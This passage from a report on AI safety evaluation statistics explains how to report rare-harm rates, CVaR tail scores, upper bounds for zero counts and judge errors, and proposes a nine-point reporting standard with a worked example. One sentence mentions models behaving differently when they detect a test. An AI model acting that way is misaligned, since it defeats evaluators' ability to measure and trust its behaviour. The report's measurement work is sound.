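An outside reader who has a good interval for a harm rate usually has no published company limit to compare it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study assessed written commitments, so a company may do better in practice than its score suggests.

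### What the guidance asks for

Official guidance is flexible about how to report risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate" as well as a numerical range. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks for measures of uncertainty and the number of runs. NIST distinguishes between a fixed benchmark and the wider population of similar questions, as described earlier.

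*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the most widely used source of practical advice, recommends reporting a standard error next to every score, using larger standard errors when questions come in related groups, and comparing models question by question. All three would improve the results above. The results for the 61 coding requests, for instance, need both the larger standard errors and the question-by-question comparisons.

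Its standard errors, however, lead to intervals that depend on the normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that such intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks. They are right, and for rare harm the problem persists well beyond a few hundred datapoints, because the approximation is accurate only when the number of harmful outputs is large.

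None of this guidance covers how to report a tail average such as CVaR, or what to claim about outcomes rarer than any in the sample. An evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a tail score that depends on a single output.

### Direct estimates, ranges and forecasts

Singh and Singh propose a rule for what the guidance leaves out. A fixed number of attempts per prompt generally can't determine what would happen over many more, so they want reports to separate direct estimates, ranges compatible with the data, and forecasts that depend on a model of what the data can't determine.

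In the earlier test of 1,000 prompts with 100 rollouts each, 980 prompts produced no harm. An evaluator wants to know how many prompts would produce harm within 10,000 attempts.

- The direct estimate is that 2% of prompts produce harm within 100 attempts, with an exact 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. It answers a different question from the one the evaluator asked, but it needs no assumption about untested attempts.
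- The range compatible with the data, for 10,000 attempts, is about 1% to 96%.
- A forecast needs an assumed shape. A beta distribution with c = 0.01 that matches the 98% of harmless prompts gives about 6%, and one with c = 0.05 gives about 18%.

Someone who saw only "6%" wouldn't know that the data are also consistent with 96%. The full counts for the 20 harmful prompts would help readers choose between the two values of c, but they can't show that a beta distribution is the right family.

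Singh and Singh also checked how wrong such forecasts can be, using the mathematics problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. They fitted a beta distribution to the results that 64 attempts per problem would give and forecast the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The reference interval in the table accounts for uncertainty in the recorded success rates.

| Problem set and model | Forecast | Reference value | 95% interval for the reference |
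|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.060 to 0.071 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.027 to 0.034 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.00001 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 to 0.0038 |

The first two forecasts are too high by about a third and two fifths, respectively. The GSM8K forecast is too low by a factor of about 200 because of a single problem out of 127. The model solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the 126 easier problems gives almost no probability to one that hard. One unusual prompt in a red-team sample could cause the same error.

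The narrow ranges that Singh and Singh computed from 64 attempts assume an unlimited number of problems. When they allowed for a realistic number, with 16 attempts at each, their simple distribution-free interval for the smaller model on MATH typically ran from practically zero to 0.42. They describe this interval as deliberately coarse, but nobody has yet worked out a sharper version for a limited number of problems, so evaluators who report ranges today will often report very wide ones.

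Their proposal concerns repeated attempts, but it also applies to forecasts across prompts. The highest elicitation probability in a test is a direct estimate, a distribution-free bound is a range, and a line fitted to the ten worst prompts is a forecast.

### A reporting standard

For tail results, a report should contain the following.

1. The population that the prompts represent, including the users, languages and period it leaves out. Singh and Singh add that a change to the prompt format, the length limit or the scoring program changes the quantity under test, so these belong here too.
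2. The number of prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt, as separate figures. If the prompts come from a smaller set of scenarios, the report should give that number as well.
3. The number of observations behind each tail figure. With yes/no scores this is the number of harmful outputs. With graded scores it is the effective tail count, together with the share of the total that comes from the single worst output.
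4. An interval and the method used to compute it. For counts the method should be exact, and for graded scores it should allow for outcomes worse than the worst one observed.
5. An upper bound wherever the count is zero, in place of a bare 0% or 100%.
6. The tail level at which the upper bound reaches the top of the scale. Beyond it, the sample gives no reassurance at all.
7. The assumptions behind any extrapolation, how far it goes beyond the data, and how well the same method predicted results that the evaluator had held back.
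8. The judge's errors, measured by people on both flagged and unflagged outputs from the model under test.
9. The expected number of harmful outputs at a stated volume of use, with its interval.

Most of these are numbers the evaluator already has. The eighth is expensive because people have to read outputs that are nearly all harmless. None of the nine requires a developer to publish dangerous prompts or answers. For claims that need more detail to check, Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to reconcile openness with security and commercial secrecy.

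### The running example, written up twice

The running example had 10,000 prompts, one output for each, and 10 harmful outputs. Suppose the judge flagged those ten and people confirmed them all. Suppose also that people read 3,000 of the other outputs, chosen at random, and found no harm, and that none of the ten belonged to the most severe category. A developer could write this:

> We tested the model on 10,000 prompts. It behaved safely 99.9% of the time, and we saw no severe failures. Its tail-risk score was 0.1.

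Each sentence is true. But the reader doesn't know where the prompts came from, might take "no severe failures" to mean that there are none, and can't interpret the score without knowing its weight. Here is the same test under the standard:

> We drew 10,000 messages at random from those users sent to our chat service in October, excluding business accounts and messages with attached files, and sampled one output for each. An automated judge flagged 10 outputs, and people confirmed that all 10 were harmful, which gives a rate of 0.1% (exact 95% interval 0.05% to 0.18%). People also read 3,000 of the 9,990 unflagged outputs and found no harm. If we allow for harm that the judge missed, the rate could be as high as 0.31%. We saw no output in the most severe category, but we can't exclude a rate of up to 0.16%. The average score of the worst 1% of outputs is 0.1 and could be as high as 0.31.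 This average is based on the same 10 harmful outputs, so it adds no information beyond the harm rate. For the worst 0.3% or any smaller share, we can't exclude the maximum score of 1. For every million messages like these, we expect about 1,000 harmful outputs, and there could be as many as 3,100. We make no forecast for deliberate attacks or for repeated attempts at one prompt.

The 0.31% is the sum of two upper limits, 0.184% for harm that the judge flags and 0.123% for harm that it misses. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the sum holds with at least 95% confidence. The 0.16% for severe outputs comes from the same method, with zero cases in both groups. This bound is so high because people read only 3,000 of the outputs that the judge passed, so the write-up also shows the developer where more review would help. If people had read all 10,000 outputs and still found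 no severe harm, the bound would be 0.03%.

### Are wide intervals useless for decisions?

An interval as wide as 0.05% to 0.18% can still be enough for a manager to decide whether to approve a release, depending on the harm rate the company accepts. The model passes if the limit is 1% and fails if it is 0.01%, because the whole interval lies below the first limit and above the second.

The test is inconclusive only when the limit falls inside the interval, and the interval's width then indicates how much more testing is needed. If the limit is 0.15% and the observed rate stayed at 0.1%, a test of about 24,000 outputs would bring the upper end of the interval just below the limit. This figure leaves out harm that the judge missed, which would need its own sample. If the true rate is almost exactly at the limit, no affordable test will settle the question, and the company has to decide on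 other grounds.

The complaint is stronger for extremely rare harms, where the limit may be one in a billion and the best available bound one in ten thousand. An interval that wide can't support approval, but leaving it out wouldn't supply the missing evidence. The decision has to rest on something else, such as safeguards around the model or tests of whether it can cause the harm at all, and the report should make that clear. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies haven't stated a measurable limit in the first place, and without one, even a very narrow interval can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

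### False reassurance and false alarm

Intervals can mislead readers in two ways. Some readers assume the interval covers all the uncertainty, although it leaves out errors caused by using prompts from the wrong population or by models behaving differently when they detect a test. Others see an interval that starts near zero and conclude that the harm may not exist. Reports can best guard against both mistakes by putting the upper limit and a list of what the interval leaves out next to the estimate, rather than in an appendix.

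Reporting an upper bound can also cause undue alarm. If a test finds no harmful answers in 300 requests, the upper bound is 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers per million requests, and a journalist could turn that into a headline. The true rate may be thousands of times lower. A report can reduce this risk by giving the count first ("none in 300") and explaining that the bound is the highest rate the test could not rule out. It should still include the bound, because without it a score of 100% from 300 prompts would look the same as a score of 100% from 300,000.

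Reporting upper bounds also corrects an incentive to test less. Suppose one developer finds no harm in 300 outputs and another finds ten cases in 10,000. On point estimates alone, the first developer's model looks perfect and the second looks worse because its developer tested more thoroughly. The upper limits are 1% for the first model and 0.18% for the second, so the second developer gets credit for ruling out higher rates of harm.

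Publishing upper bounds works only if every developer does it, because a developer that publishes them while competitors report 100% may look less safe. Navaie treats stricter standards in general as a coordination problem that puts the first adopter at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to put the bound for zero counts into official guidance, where it would apply to every company at once.

### Choosing the tail level before the test

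An evaluator who picks the tail level α after seeing the results can choose the one that makes the model look best. Two models in an earlier example looked identical at α = 0.999 but differed fivefold at α = 0.9999. The evaluator should fix α in advance or use bounds that hold for all tail levels at once, as Snell and colleagues do.

An evaluator who wants m observations in the tail of a sample of n can set the CVaR level α to 1 − m/n. The lowest valid upper bound on CVaR is then 3/m of the maximum score, so the choice of m also limits how much reassurance the test can give.

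| Observations in the tail | α for 1,000 prompts | α for 10,000 prompts | α for 100,000 prompts | Lowest valid bound, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 30% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.9997 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 3% |

This rule prevents the worst abuse, which is reporting a score at α = 0.999 from 1,000 prompts. But if it is used alone, the harms that count depend on the testing budget. The same model also gets a worse score in a larger test. With exponential losses, a developer who went from 10,000 prompts to 100,000 and kept 100 observations in the tail would report a score 41% higher.

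It is better to choose α based on the decision the report will inform. If that decision depends on the worst one in 1,000 outputs, α is 0.999, and getting 100 observations in the tail requires 100,000 prompts. An evaluator who can run only 10,000 should report CVaR at α = 0.99, where the sample supports it, and give a distribution-free bound at α = 0.999, even though that bound can't be below 30% of the maximum possible score. Developers who want their scores compared should also agree on one α that all of their samples can support.

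With yes/no scores, the evaluator should instead plan for the number of harmful outputs, because the precision depends on that number and not on α.
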